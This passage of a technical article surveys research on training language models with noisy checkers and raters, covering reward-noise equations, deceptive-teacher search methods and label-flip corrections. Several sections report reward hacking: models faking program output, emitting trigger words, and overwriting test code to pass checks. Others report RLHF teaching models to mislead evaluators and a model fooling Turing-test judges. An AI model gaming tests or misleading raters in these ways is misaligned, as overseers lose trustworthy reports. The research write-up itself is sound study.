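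expected change in p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the right answer. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1, and more training makes the model worse.

For the reward–inaction rule, the replicator equation gives an expected change in p of −aJp(1 − p). The sign condition is the same as for GRPO, but GRPO's expected change contains the square of p(1 − p) because GRPO moves the score instead of the probability. Late in training, p shrinks exponentially on the average path under reward–inaction, so each tenfold cut takes the same number of further steps. Under GRPO, p shrinks only as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so reaching 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many steps as reaching 1%. If the checker never rejects a right answer,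 σ shrinks along with p, and p falls as 1/t² instead.

Rad and colleagues find that when J is positive, the checker's errors slow the model down but don't change what it eventually learns, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. By their equation, that is correct only while the model is wrong about half the time. With both error rates at 25%, which gives a J of 0.5, getting from 50% wrong to 1% wrong takes about five times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and getting to 0.1% takes about 14 times as many.

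The equation describes only the average path so, as with reward–inaction, it can't give the chance of wrong lock-in.

It also has a resting point at p = 1. A model that never produces the right answer never gets rewarded for it, so Rad and colleagues conclude that this training can strengthen solutions the model already has but cannot reliably create new ones. A very rare right answer has almost the same problem, because the model may never produce it during training. In their experiment, the model writes 16 responses per problem over all of training. An answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 15% chance of appearing among them, unless training on other problems makes it more likely.

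### The experiment

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems and ran the tests for each to decide whether a program was right. Then they flipped the verdicts at random, at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, which is two passes through the problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. Afterwards it solved:

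| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold was at J = 0, as the theory predicts. When J was above zero, accuracy rose throughout training, and faster for higher J. At J = 0 it barely changed, and just below zero it collapsed.

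The size of that collapse is harder to explain. A J of −0.1 should move the model more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet the model lost 12.6 points at −0.1 and gained at most 3.2 at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero. Those extra rejections would have pushed the true J lower.

The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome, even when errors are random. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but by those rates the checker with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The factor σ explains the difference better. For a problem the model gets wrong 87% of the time, a checker that passes 70% of wrong answers produces much more variable rewards than one that passes none. Dividing by the larger σ makes learning about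 2.3 times slower at the start.

The experiment did not test the claim about where training eventually ends up. After 1,410 updates the models with noisy checkers were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. They also tested only one starting model and one kind of task, with no penalty for departing from that model, and all of the checker's errors were random.

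### Does random noise change only the rate?

Other experiments had mixed results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the larger Qwen3 8B on programming problems. Accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a maths test by about 4 points. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, even though J was 0.4, well above zero.

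Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similar difference between models. They trained the models on sums with decimals and had the checker reject half of all correct answers at random. After 500 steps, Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.1%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 80.0%, compared with 93.5%.

These losses are compatible with a theory about the limit, but developers have fixed budgets, and at the end of a budget slower learning looks like lower accuracy. If training includes the penalty for departing from the starting model, even perfect training falls short of optimal, and the theory predicts that a smaller J makes this permanent shortfall larger because it weakens the pull of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used such a penalty, and random flips there lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7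 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from leaving out clipping, since Gupta and Joshi note that a short run with clipping recovered about 6 points.

### The wrong answer that passes most often

Rad and colleagues allow for many right and wrong answers, but they assume that the checker passes every wrong answer equally often. This assumption lets them describe the checker with one false-positive rate, and so one J. Real checkers pass some wrong answers much more often than others.

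Suppose right answers pass 90% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 5%. A rare kind of wrong answer, perhaps a program that looks up the expected outputs and prints them, passes 98% of the time. At the start of training, the model gives right answers 30% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 69% and the rare kind 1%. On average, 6.3% of wrong answers pass, so J is 0.84, which looks excellent.

On the average path of the reward–inaction rule, each kind of answer has a share proportional to its starting share times e^(adt), where a is the step size, d is the kind's pass rate and t is the number of steps. With a = 0.01, accuracy peaks at 94% after about 700 steps, then falls to 50% after about 4,250 steps and 10% after about 7,000. In the limit, the model gives only the wrong answer that was rare at the start.

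The starting value of J gave no warning because J changes during training. As the ordinary wrong answers die out, the rare kind makes up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, so the false-positive rate rises. J reaches zero exactly when accuracy peaks, and it ends at −0.08. A developer who stopped at 700 steps would see only the improvement. The sign of J always shows correctly whether accuracy is rising or falling, but its starting value is a poor guide to final accuracy.

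In the limit, GRPO also settles on the rare kind of answer that passes more often than the right answers, but it gets there far more slowly. It moves scores in proportion to how often the model gives each answer, so common answers gain faster than rare ones, and the rare kind becomes less likely at first. If the ordinary wrong answers count as a single kind, the average path takes thousands of times longer to reverse than it took to reach 90% accuracy. That calculation is for one prompt in isolation. A trick that works on every prompt is rewarded on every prompt, and since all prompts share the same weights, it could spread much sooner.

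A model can also only try to solve a problem; it can't simply choose to give the right answer. If it succeeds 20% of the time early in training, its honest attempts in this example pass the checker only 22% of the time, so a trick needs to pass only slightly more often than that to do better.

### Models that find the checker's mistakes

Egashira and colleagues tested tricks like this. Their checker passed every correct sum and any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", Qwen3-1.7B solved 0.6% of the sums instead of 85.6%, because it had learned to write Python-like code and then invent the output. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly went on reasoning correctly. But once nearly every response passed, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

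When the "python" trick was set to work only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about step 100. This fits the comparison of pass rates, because correct sums always pass, so trying to solve the sums passes more often than the trick once the model can solve enough of them. At 50%, the model never took up the trick, even though it initially solved only about 20% of the sums.

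Rarity probably explains that last result. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two of the phrases were about equally associated with worse-than-average responses. One of them, "reason step by", was in 12.8% of responses at the start, and the model that could exploit it ended with an accuracy of 2%. The other, "let me verify", was in 5.9%, and that model reached 89%. As in the GRPO equation, a wrong habit that starts out rare can die out before it spreads. A different Qwen model never wrote "python" at all, so that loophole didn't harm it.

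The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted sums that were slightly too high or slightly too low. The results were worse when it accepted errors in only one direction, even though it made fewer mistakes.

Models have found loopholes that nobody planted, too. Gupta and Joshi collect several cases:

- In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the checker was a language model that tended to approve of responses with a promising opening. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".
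- Li and colleagues trained a model against another language-model judge ten times. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.
- Wu and Tang let models overwrite the program that tested their code. One model came to cheat in 99.9% of its responses and could solve only 1.2% of the problems.

Not every loophole leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were incomplete by accident. About 48% of the programs that passed these tests but failed stricter ones were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). But the model didn't learn to produce more of these wrong programs over 800 steps, and Gupta and Joshi report no loss of accuracy on other problems. This is probably because no single habit got wrong programs past the tests.

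Wrong answer keys are a more ordinary problem. If the key for a question is wrong, the checker always accepts one wrong answer and rejects the right one, however good it is on other questions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built a maths dataset in which every key was a wrong answer the model itself had given. Training on it produced scores 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct keys. They also hand-checked 600 database questions from a widely used dataset and corrected 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected versions.

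### Random rewards that raised scores

If J is zero, the theory predicts no progress. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way with coin-toss rewards improved little or got worse.

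Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far training encourages a token above its old probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 1% gets no more encouragement once it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down about equally often, and clipping can turn this into a drift towards whatever the model already tends to do. Rad and colleagues leave this effect out of their equation because they assume steps too small to reach the limit.

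Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing Python code that it can't run. Its responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. This shift can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because if the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have gained only about 11.5 percentage points.

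*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test questions before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since spurious rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points on a 2025 competition too recent for the model to have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular network layers, where, it argues, training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

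The gains may have other explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. Gupta and Joshi say that it found the bias too small to matter and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the starting scores in several such studies were too low, because a better prompt alone would have raised them. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by 24.1 points by rewarding it for matching incorrect answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were in fact correct.

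The cause is still unsettled, but all these accounts attribute the gain to something the model already had or to how researchers measured it, not to learning mathematics from random rewards. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues themselves write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Correcting for the errors

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can adjust its rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

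(r − false-positive rate) / J

Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, just as with a perfect checker, but the rewards vary more when J is small. For the 45% teacher, approval becomes 5.5 and rejection becomes −4.5. The forward correction instead reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average. It needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker.

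Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected right answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the two corrections gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The backward correction has a limited role in GRPO. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both changes when it standardises the rewards in each group. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after standardisation, where it mainly changes the step size.

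Both corrections also assume that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. If it doesn't, rescaling approvals and rejections can't help, because a wrong answer that passes 98% of the time still gets more reward on average than a right answer that passes 90% of the time. Incorrect answer keys cause the same problem. Even when Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, it did no better than plain GRPO.

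The assumption that the checker's errors are independent may also fail. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that responses to one prompt come from one model and tend to share a format, so a checker that rejects one correct answer may reject the others too. The paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in groups of eight responses, although Gupta and Joshi caution that the prompt's difficulty may account for some of the correlation.

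Information from outside the faulty checker does help. Egashira and colleagues replaced their checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this one step in ten was enough to recover most of the accuracy in the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" runs needed it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Li and colleagues instead retrained their judge to reject the tricks that models had found, which prevented all the collapses they had seen. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

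## A teacher who is wrong more often than right

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a checker with a J just below zero ruined the model. Yet a teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, because a learner that knows the teacher is usually wrong can reverse every reply. Researchers have found a way for the learner to discover this when it is searching for a point on a line rather than choosing from a list.

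### Searching along a line

Oommen's *Stochastic Searching on the Line and Its Applications to Parameter Learning* introduced the stochastic point location problem. A learner tries to find a target between 0 and 1. It proposes a point, and the teacher replies that the target is to the left or to the right. Each reply is correct with probability p. Oommen was thinking of an algorithm with a setting that makes it sluggish if too small and erratic if too large. Each trial gives a hint, which may be wrong, about whether to raise or lower the setting.

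His method divides the line into N equal steps. The learner moves one step in the direction the teacher indicates, but stays where it is if that step would take it past 0 or 1.

The learner never stops moving, so the useful quantity is the share of time πᵢ that it spends at each point i/N in the long run. Over a long period, it must cross from point i to point i + 1 as often as it crosses back. To the left of the target, it steps right with probability p and left with probability 1 − p, so

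πᵢ p = πᵢ₊₁(1 − p), which gives πᵢ₊₁/πᵢ = p/(1 − p)

On either side of the target, each step towards it multiplies the share by p/(1 − p). The two points next to the target have equal shares, because the learner crosses between them with probability p in both directions.

In Oommen's example, the line has eight steps and the target is at 0.65. If p is 0.7, the ratio is 7/3, and the learner spends about 60% of its time at the two points nearest the target, 0.625 and 0.75. If p is 0.3, the ratio is 3/7, so the shares shrink towards the target. The learner spends about 1.5% of its time at the two nearest points and about 54% at 0, the end farther from the target. If p is exactly 0.5, it spends the same time at all nine points, because the replies don't depend on where the target is.

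For p above 0.5, Oommen proved that the learner's average position approaches the target as N grows. This happens because its typical error is a fixed number of steps, and the steps get shorter. At p = 0.7, the learner is on average about 0.75 steps beyond the nearest pair of points. With 64 steps and a target at 0.9123, the average position over 100 simulated runs moved from 0.5 to 0.910 in under 128 replies. A teacher with p close to 0.5 is much less useful. At p = 0.51, the average error is about 24 steps on a long line, and the learner needs about 50 replies to gain one step.

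### Exposing a liar

A random walk that ends up near 0 could mean that the target is there, or that the target is somewhere else and the teacher is usually wrong. In *Parameter Learning from Stochastic Teachers and Stochastic Compulsive Liars*, Raghunath, Oommen and Kuipers presented what they believed was the first method that works in both cases. They call a teacher informative if p is above 0.5 and deceptive, or a "stochastic compulsive liar", if p is below 0.5.

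Each round of the search divides the current interval into three equal parts and gives each part its own reward–inaction learner, which chooses between the left and right halves of that part. The learner picks a half, draws a random point from it and asks the teacher which way the target lies. The answer counts as approval if it matches the half the learner picked. If the target is to the left of the entire part, an informative teacher approves of the left half with probability p and the right half with probability 1 − p, so the learner should settle on the left half.

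After 250 steps, the verdict for that part is "left" or "right" if the corresponding half has reached a probability of 99.5%, and "inside" otherwise. The three verdicts together determine which parts to keep:

| First part | Second part | Third part | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | first |
| inside | left | left | first |
| right | left | left | first and second |
| right | inside | left | second |
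| right | right | left | second and third |
| right | right | inside | third |
| right | right | right | third |

Three verdicts, each with three possible values, make 27 combinations, but only these seven are consistent. "Left" for the first part and "right" for the third, for example, would put the target on both sides of the interval at once.

For the part that contains the target, it hardly matters what the learner settles on, because the table keeps that part whether the answer is left, right or neither. This helps because a reward–inaction learner tends to settle on one answer even when the teacher rewards both equally often.

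A teacher who is wrong more often than right reverses the verdicts, which often produces an impossible combination. But if the target is in the first part, the three reversed verdicts may all point to the right. An informative teacher would produce the same verdicts for a target in the third part, so the search would discard the correct part with no sign of an error.

Raghunath and colleagues therefore run the first round on an enlarged interval, from −1 to 2. The target is between 0 and 1, so it must be in the middle part. The learner knows before it asks that the correct verdict is "right" for the first part and "left" for the third. If both verdicts come back reversed, it returns to the original interval and from then on treats every approval as a disapproval and vice versa.

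In a complete run printed in the paper, the target is 0.9123 and the teacher is right only 10% of the time. The first round gives "left, left, right", which is impossible, so the learner marks the teacher as deceptive. With the replies reversed, the next round gives "right" three times, and the learner keeps the interval from 0.667 to 1. Nine more rounds narrow the interval to between 0.906 and 0.915, and the learner's estimate is the midpoint, 0.9105. The run takes 8,250 replies, at 750 per round.

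In their main experiments, Raghunath and colleagues ran the search 50 times at each of six values of p: 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The average estimate was between 0.9121 and 0.9124 at every setting, so the liars were as useful as the honest teachers. At p = 0.35 the search needed 25 rounds to reach 0.906, and they found consistent convergence only for p below 0.4 or above 0.6. The approximate formula for wrong lock-in explains much of this. With their step size of 0.2, a learner that starts with no preference between the halves picks the wrong one about 5% of the time at p = 0.35 and about 12% at p = 0.4. Smaller steps and longer rounds would narrow the range around 0.5 where the search fails, but no method can eliminate it, because at exactly 0.5 the replies carry no information.

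The automata aren't essential for exposing the liar. A learner could ask one question with a known answer five times and go with the majority of the replies. If the teacher is right either 10% or 90% of the time, this gives the wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time. (For a teacher who is right either 45% or 55% of the time, the same confidence takes about 540 questions.)

The method works only if p is the same for every question. Raghunath and colleagues explicitly assume that the extra intervals don't affect the teacher's replies. A teacher who is reliable about points outside the original interval but usually wrong about points inside it would pass the first round. The learner would then trust every later reply and end up far from the target.

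Later methods are faster than Oommen's walk. One arranges the points of the line as a binary tree, so that the learner can jump between distant points instead of moving to a neighbour. This makes it orders of magnitude faster, but its guarantee requires p to be above about 0.618, the value at which two correct replies in a row are as likely as one wrong reply. A symmetrical version of the tree also handles teachers with p below about 0.382. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) argues that classifying the teacher first and searching afterwards is unsuitable when the learner may need an answer at any time. Its method does both at once. This is possible because the target can't be to the left of 0 or to the right of 1, so the correct replies at those points are already known.

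### Comparing sources with one another

A question about the capital of Australia has no such endpoints, but a learner with several teachers can compare them. *On Solving the Problem of Identifying Unreliable Sensors*, by Yazidi, Oommen and Goodwin, studies a group of sensors that all report on the same yes-or-no fact. Reliable sensors are right more than half the time, unreliable ones are right less than half the time, and nobody tells the learner the true answer.

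Each sensor gets a reward–inaction learner, which learns whether that sensor tends to agree or disagree with the majority of the others. In a group of ten sensors, seven might be right 80% of the time and three right 30% of the time. A reliable sensor would then agree with the majority of the other nine about 70% of the time, and an unreliable one about 33%. The learners can therefore separate the two groups, and the system can ignore the unreliable sensors or adjust their reports to make them informative.

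The proof assumes that "truth prevails", meaning that if one reliable sensor is left out, the expected number of correct reports from the others is still more than half the size of the whole group. In the example, the expected number is 5.7 and the threshold is 5. An extension of Condorcet's jury theorem then shows that the majority is right more often than the average member of the group, and the rest of the proof follows from this.

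Yazidi and colleagues also prove a result for the opposite case, in which "lying prevails" and the reliable sensors are the ones that tend to disagree with the majority. But we can't tell from the reports alone which case applies. Suppose that seven sensors are right 20% of the time, three are right 70% of the time, and the truth is always the opposite of what it was in the first example. They produce the same pattern of reports as the first ten sensors, so the same procedure would form the same two groups and label the wrong one reliable.

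In *Game-Theoretic Learning for Sensor Reliability Evaluation without Knowledge of the Ground Truth*, Yazidi, Hammer and colleagues later presented a method that makes no assumption about the group's average reliability. Such a method may well separate the groups, but in this model, deciding which group to believe still requires outside information.

The proof also requires each sensor to err equally often whether the true answer is yes or no, and to err independently of the others. People who share a misconception do not err independently, and their agreement makes them look reliable.

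### Questions on which people are usually wrong

A rater who knows nothing about a two-way question and guesses will be right half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't make a teacher deceptive. For raters to be wrong more often than right, something has to attract them to the wrong answer.

A program that imitates a person can make human judges wrong more often than right. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, the judges chose it as the person in 73% of its games, so reversing their verdicts would have been more accurate than following them.

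Whether the teacher is deceptive can also depend on who the raters are. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions, online participants were right 35% of the time. Undergraduates were right 55% of the time, which isn't clearly different from chance.

Persuasive arguments can have a similar effect, though the evidence is mixed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-way quiz questions while a chat partner argued for a particular answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. People were still right more often than wrong on average, but the rates varied so much from person to person (a standard deviation of 32 percentage points) that some people were probably worse than chance.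 In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators were wrong more often than right on average, misjudging 58.5% of a model's answers to two-way reading questions after training had made its arguments more convincing.

Other errors are hard to see. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to check each section of chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors. A single annotator caught only 21% of the sections that medical experts later judged to contain errors. When an answer had one or two sections and all of them contained errors, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

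The 21% could be too high or too low. The experts mostly reviewed sections that had already caused disagreement, among the annotators or between them and a language model, and they saw comments describing the suspected errors. This may have made them too ready to find errors. But if the annotators and the language model all missed the errors in a section, the experts saw it only where the researchers had deliberately induced an error. When two experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

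These annotators were usually wrong about sections with errors, but they weren't compulsive liars. They flagged bad sections more often than good ones, so their J was positive, and the experts' decision confirmed 87% of their flags. If they approved or rejected a learner's work section by section, the learner would get a weak push in the right direction on average, although some particular errors might pass every time.

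In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how it held up when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. A learner trained on these ratings would move away from the most accurate of the four.

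The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to agree. Making the model more agreeable than its default also didn't significantly raise its ratings.

Other studies found a similar preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. These figures measure approval rather than factual mistakes.

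The preference labels that developers train on show a milder bias toward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these labels and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Flattery therefore probably turns raters into deceptive teachers on some questions but not all.

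### Test items with known answers

People who collect ratings often mix in items whose answers they already know, sometimes called gold questions, and drop raters who miss too many. The first round on the enlarged interval uses the same idea. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 gold questions right very probably errs on fewer than 14% of items of that kind.

Test items may differ from the other items raters see. An item usually has a known answer because someone could settle it easily, so test items tend to be easy. Most errors on easy items are slips, which leave p well above 0.5. On hard items, raters fall back on cues such as fluency, confidence or agreement with their own views, and p can drop below 0.5 if those cues favour the wrong answer.

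The Turing test had a check of this sort. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to make sure that judges could recognise a weak opponent, and the judges identified the human 77% of the time. A developer who relied on that check would also trust the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5, and would be wrong in 73% of those games. Testing the judges on GPT-4.5 instead would lead the developer to reverse all the verdicts, including the mostly correct ones on ELIZA. No single correction works for both systems, because the judges' p depends on which one they are judging. Wen and colleagues had also trained their evaluators on warm-up examples and checked their error rates, but this didn't prevent the 58.5%.

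Fact-checking shows more directly how errors vary from item to item. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined statements that crowd workers often misjudged. Some workers had answered at random, but the remaining errors seemed to depend on the statement. In most of these cases, the worker had found a fact-checking site with the correct verdict and then changed the answer to fit a personal opinion. Such a worker could do well on test items about which they have no opinion.

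A teacher who is usually right can still be wrong more often than right on some questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that when only one of two responses to a question with a definite answer was correct, people preferred it 74% of the time. If this were the rate on every question, a learner could find all the right answers given enough feedback. But people would also average 74% if they were right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A learner that treated each question separately would then settle on the wrong answer to a fifth of them, and more feedback would reinforce those errors.

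To find such questions, developers can have experts with more time settle a sample of the hard items and measure p for each type of item. Where p is well below 0.5, they could in principle reverse the raters' verdicts, as the learner on the line does. This works only if they can recognise the type of item without knowing the answer. The Turing test's organisers could, because they knew which games involved GPT-4.5. Cecil and Freedman's annotators were unreliable on the sections that contained errors. A developer who could already identify those sections wouldn't need the annotators.

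## Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters judge the same pair of responses twice and choose differently, unlike a rater with a firm misconception, who gives the same label every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much" better, and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better.

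These figures are rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%. Some raters may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

Two different raters agree about as often as one rater who labels the same pair twice. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found 62.7% agreement between raters on 500 pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was close to 80% in *TaP* (2025), which used 300 prompts, but only 57.6% among the three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. Different raters can disagree because their opinions differ, so one rater's repeated labels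 are better evidence of mistakes.

Random slips in 20% of labels would be enough to explain the 68% agreement. Suppose the ten people had a definite preference on every pair, and each label was independently reversed with probability ε. Two labels for a pair agree if both are right or both are reversed, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². At ε = 0.2 this is exactly 0.68.

### What random flips do to a preference

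In the Bradley–Terry model, even a careful rater doesn't always choose the same response. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers A to B, and suppose that an accident such as a misclick then reverses the label with probability ε. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and the label survived, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

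The factor 1 − 2ε is the J of a checker that errs equally often in both directions. If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A reward model fits its score differences to the log-odds of the observed rate, so it learns a difference of 1.05 instead of 2.2.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the better response still wins more than half of the observed comparisons. At one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above one half, every observed preference is reversed.

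The strength of preference doesn't survive as well as the order. With ε = 0.2:

| True rate | True log-odds | Observed rate | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The observed rate cannot exceed 80%, so a near-unanimous preference looks hardly stronger than a 90% one. This affects the language model as well as the scores. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the exact solution for RLHF and DPO gives A 99% of the probability if the score difference is 2.2, but 89% if it is 1.05. Developers cannot fully compensate by lowering β, because that scales every difference by the same factor, while flips shrink large differences more than small ones.

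### A loss that undoes the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips in the training formula itself. Let L(reported) be DPO's usual loss for a label, and L(reversed) the loss if the label had said the opposite. Robust DPO uses

[(1 − ε) L(reported) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 this is about 1.33 L(reported) − 0.33 L(reversed). In the example, 74% of labels favour A and 26% favour B, so the loss for preferring A gets an average weight of 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.9, the same as it would without flips. This works for any p and any ε below one half, so on average the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The backward correction for faulty checkers uses the same idea.

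To use the formula, developers need to know ε, and they can't work it out from the pair's labels alone. An observed rate of 0.74 fits a true rate of 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2, a true rate of 0.98 with a flip rate of 0.25, or a true rate of 0.74 with no flips. If the flip rate is really 0.2 and developers put in 0.1, they recover a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9. If they put in 0.3, they get 1.1, which isn't a probability, and the model can then keep lowering its loss forever by widening the gap between the two responses. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

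The ten people's repeated labels are ambiguous in the same way. Raters who make no mistakes but prefer one answer 80% of the time on every pair would also repeat themselves 68% of the time. Their labels would need no correction, and robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would turn an 80% preference into certainty.

Misclicks should affect easy pairs as well as hard ones, so easy pairs can help distinguish slips from weak preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs over up to ten sessions in two weeks. The two studies had 30 and 82 participants. In the larger one, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs. A uniform flip rate could therefore be at most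 about 1%, and most of the inconsistency came from close decisions. Close decisions explain the chatbot raters' inconsistency less easily, because those raters failed to repeat even a "much better" judgment in about a quarter of cases.

Knowing ε doesn't make flips free. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The result assumes a simplified model, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the response, and a starting model whose responses are varied enough to cover those features. Compared with clean labels, the bound is 1.7 times as large at ε = 0.2, 5 times at 0.4 and 50 times at 0.49. Keeping it the same takes 2.8, 25 and 2,500 times as many comparisons. The cost rises without limit as ε approaches one half.

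An older remedy, label smoothing, looks similar but has a plus sign:

(1 − ε) L(reported) + ε L(reversed)

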